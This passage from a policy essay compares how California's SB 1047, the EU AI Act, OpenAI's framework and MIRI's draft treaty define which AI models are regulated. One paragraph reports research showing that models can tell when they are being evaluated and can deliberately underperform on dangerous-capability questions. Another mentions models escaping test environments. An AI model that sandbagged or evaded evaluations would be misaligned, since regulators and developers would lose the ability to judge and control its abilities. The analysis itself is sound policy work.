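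A coalition of trade associations made this complaint to the legislature on 8 May. Its letter, published by the software industry group SIIA (2024), said there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. The coalition also called the whole definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. That is a better objection to the 10²⁶ figure than to the similarity clause, which could cover small models. But the clause measured general performance, so a specialised model that was good at designing toxins and bad at everything else would have escaped both tests.

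Under the bill text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could claim an exemption for a model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked dangerous abilities, or than one that was already exempt. A developer that got this wrong in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The Analogue Act offers sellers no similar protection. But AI developers had to certify their claims under penalty of perjury, and the coalition thought it was nearly impossible to be as certain as this required.

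The legislature removed the similarity clause in June 2024, mainly because of its reach. The clause would have kept the bill up to date, but critics feared that over time it would cover smaller models that had caught up with the leaders of 2024, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that startups were lobbying hard against the bill that week. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told a public meeting, "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The new text covered only models that required more than 10²⁶ operations and whose computation cost over $100 million at market prices.

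Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations might cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶.

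Legislators later changed California's *SB 1047* so that the definition would no longer update automatically. Instead, a state agency would have to revise it by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Legislators had narrowed the bill to reassure startups, which made it more open to that criticism.

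### Designation in Europe

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The European Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the act, this power is meant to complement the threshold.

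Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its benchmark results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it;
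- the number of registered end users.

The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This makes designation a better fit than a compute threshold for models that become stronger with better software. But like the eight factors in ATF's firearms rule, the criteria have no fixed weights, so a developer can't calculate whether its model will be designated.

The procedure in Article 52 makes up for much of that uncertainty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities, and can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, and it must publish a list of the models it classifies. It can also designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A designated developer can ask for reassessment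 after six months if it has new reasons. Because designation is a dated decision, a developer that could not have predicted it still learns of its new duties before it can breach them, whereas a drug seller may learn that a substance was covered only from a jury's verdict.

One part of the system does resemble the drug problem, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, including one trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. As the act is worded, a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and finds that it matches the leading models has to report itself, but the act doesn't give a number for how close the match must be. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can restrict access to a model, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market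 access*.

The definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to the most advanced models at the time, while SB 1047's clause used 2024 as a fixed reference point. A small model that matched the leading models of two years earlier would have been covered in California but might not be in Europe, even if it had all the capabilities that had worried people in those models.

As of late November 2026 the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation. The panel of scientists, whose members took up their posts in June, had held two regular meetings and contributed questions that the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether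 the act covers a model that escapes during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as the news site Arab48 reported in October. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model may exclude a model still in development, as it may exclude an unreleased teacher model. If it does, the Commission can't designate a model in development, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

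### Thresholds set by ability

Several developers have written thresholds based directly on the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by what they could do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Under the 2025 version, a model was "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model graded "High" needed safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needed them during development.

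In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at that level, a classification it discusses in *Path to Astra*, and it began the release two days later. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The classification therefore restricted access to some of the model's abilities but did not prevent its release.

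OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided the result. Its willingness to put its own product in the top category is some evidence that such frameworks can restrain a company. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for a binding federal law, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that a company can change a threshold it set itself.

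A legislature could adopt a threshold based on capability, and SB 1047 nearly did. Besides covering models by size, the bill defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This definition is closer to the legislature's concern than any compute threshold. But a developer can't measure a model's hazardous capabilities before training it, and may not be able to measure them reliably afterwards.

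Test results depend on how hard the testers try. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games with one harness (the software around the model) and 98.6% with another, so a legal threshold of 80% would have covered it only with the second. SB 1047 dealt with this by counting abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out. The trade associations objected that this judged a model by what people could do after breaking its safeguards. As with unfinished pistol frames, the law has to say how much further work is too much for the item to count, but with AI nobody knows in advance what further work would bring out the most ability.

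Tests can also miss a dangerous ability if testers make too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 tries. If testers try 10 times, the chance that they see no success is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 300 tries it falls to about 5%. An attacker who can check the results and run 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. One success proves that the model has the ability, but repeated failures only limit how often it could succeed under the conditions of the test.

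A model may also act differently if it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro could in effect pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. A model would need both skills to hide an ability from a company deciding how to classify it. The experiments show that these skills are within reach, but not that any model has used them this way. Chemists do not have this problem, because a cannabinoid binds to a receptor in the same way whether or not the result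 will be used in court.

Companies also have mixed incentives. They want high scores on benchmarks that customers read, but a high score on a hacking test may bring extra duties and delay a release. Outside testers would reduce that conflict, as long as the law also specified how much effort they must put in.

### Rules based on the company

All these definitions start from a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) Their approach avoids several of the substitutions in the previous sections, because a company covered for its size has the same duties whether or not it distills a model, adopts a sparse design or relies on inference.

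A company also knows its own size long before it trains anything, and accountants have established ways to measure it. California's SB 53 already relies partly on size. Its stricter duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has gross revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Counting affiliates stops a company from escaping those duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. But the revenue test applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it only narrows the law's reach. A company with $50 billion in revenue that kept every run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53.

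Revenue is also a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A startup that raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a leading model and still fall below California's revenue threshold. A test based on research spending would catch it, though companies would argue over what counts as AI research, as they do over which computation counts. Neither test would reach a small group that downloaded a strong open model and improved it cheaply. A company-wide rule also covers all of a large company's projects, most of which are harmless. That is reasonable for duties that concern how the company runs itself, such as protecting model parameters from theft or having a safety plan, but makes less sense for a duty to test every model.

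A related idea is a self-regulatory organisation, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. As Lawfare describes it, the rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a member could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could change its detailed standards quickly, but a law would still have to define "frontier developer".

### A treaty that also limits research

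In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training an existing model with more than 10²³. Inspectors would monitor runs of 10²² operations or more, with access to the training data under rules that protect private and secret material.

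These limits would be actual prohibitions, and they are very low. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the monitoring limit in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Training DeepSeek's V3 took three times the permitted 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that amount by the middle of 2025, and many of their developers had published the parameters. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people using those models, so it restricts large modifications to them. Gun law has a similar difficulty with guns that people built before the rules changed. The limit on modifications, 10²³, is about 3% of V3's training compute, far stricter than the one third in the European guidelines. Some known methods that greatly improve a model on particular tasks would still fit under it.

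A fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would also become less effective over time. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, after about four years a developer could stay within the limit and match the performance that took 10²⁶ operations at the start. At six times a year, it would take about two and a half years. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms. No other proposal is designed to slow the arrival of substitutes in this way. In the earlier formula, L / (L + s), officials usually try to reduce L, the time they take to respond. This rule would instead increase s, the time it takes to find the next substitute.

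Developers would have clear notice of the compute limits, and inspectors could measure compliance. The research limits are much harder to define. More efficient training helps people who build speech recognition and medical software as much as anyone building a superintelligence. Researchers often don't know before an experiment whether it will make training more efficient, so officials would be judging plans by their possible results. A government that banned publishing such results would face the same free-speech arguments that American courts are hearing over files for 3D-printed guns.

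Whether this breadth is justified depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the outcome is. If MIRI is right about the danger, the lost research matters little by comparison. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny will see a treaty that bans ordinary science to prevent something that almost certainly won't happen. Arguing over the treaty's wording won't settle this disagreement about which models are dangerous.

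### Where the drug comparison is weak

Police don't know who will sell the next designer drug, but the companies that train the leading AI models are well known. One of SB 1047's backers spoke of "an extraordinarily small number of companies". Arab48 reported that the Commission wrote to more than 30 developers in August 2026 to ask about their safety measures. Officials can do this because there are so few AI companies. The small number also affects the choice between rules and standards. In the invented figures used earlier for Kaplow's comparison, a rule became cheaper than a standard after 100 uses. A regulator that considers a few dozen models a year may not reach that number before the technology changes, so judging models one at a time could be cheaper.

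A small, known group also has a disadvantage, because officials can pressure its members without publishing a rule. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on criteria it has not specified. If so, AI developers have less notice of what is prohibited than sellers of drug analogues, who can at least read a statute.

The penalties also differ. Courts are strictest about vagueness in criminal law, which is why the knowledge requirement in *McFadden* matters so much. Breaking the AI laws now in force mostly leads to fines, and designation under European law applies only from the decision onwards. A legislature can reasonably accept a less precise definition if the companies it covers have to file a report and run some tests. The comparison is closer if the law imposes a prohibition, as MIRI's treaty does, or requires a sworn statement, as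 SB 1047 did. Wiener refused to require a licence for training large models, saying that he didn't want the government deciding which ones people could train.

The biggest difference from drug analogues is motive. Someone who sells XLR-11 after the DEA lists JWH-018 is usually trying to get around the law, so a court can look for signs of concealment. A developer that matches a regulated model's ability with a tenth of the compute has usually just become more efficient. A test of purpose would therefore miss most such models, and punishing developers for the improvement would be perverse. The law needs to identify these models regardless of the developer's motive.

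The comparison is still useful for definitions. Whatever the penalty and the motive, a rule based on "similar" performance must specify what the performance is compared with, on which measure, and how close it has to be. Chemists could not agree on what counts as similar for drugs, even with a century of structural diagrams, and AI benchmarks change every year.

### Keeping a number as a first filter

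Caputo (2025) sets out the case for using a compute threshold to decide where regulators should look. Large training runs need chips that regulators can track, and scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce. Officials can therefore prepare and concentrate on big companies, which can best bear the burden, while leaving ordinary users alone. Underperforming on a test also doesn't change a model's training compute.

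The Chemical Weapons Convention uses its schedules to decide which chemicals must be declared and inspected, but its ban also covers unlisted toxic chemicals intended as weapons. The EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent for AI, because models above its training-compute threshold are only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 300 models a year that could conceivably be dangerous, and that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $300 million. If a compute threshold filters them down to 20, testing costs $20 million. If five of the 300 are dangerous and four of those are among the 20, the regulator saves $280 million but misses one dangerous model.

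The argument against the threshold is that this success rate falls over time and nobody notices. After two years of more efficient training, perhaps only two of the five dangerous models are above the threshold. The regulator still tests 20 models and still finds some dangerous ones, so its records look much the same. Caputo sees growing evidence that developers are reaching the end of improving models mainly by enlarging pre-training. That would speed up the decline, because the scaling laws behind the threshold describe that kind of training. The most capable models have probably continued to use a great deal of compute since Caputo wrote in February 2025, but the threshold can keep catching them while missing an increasing number of other models that are capable enough to do harm.

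A regulator can check for this by testing some models below the threshold. In the example, evaluating the ten that score highest on public benchmarks would add $10 million. If several turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would know that the threshold was too high, and it could designate those models while it lowered the threshold. If training above the threshold were banned, as in MIRI's draft, a developer could not legally train a model above it to show that the limit was too strict.
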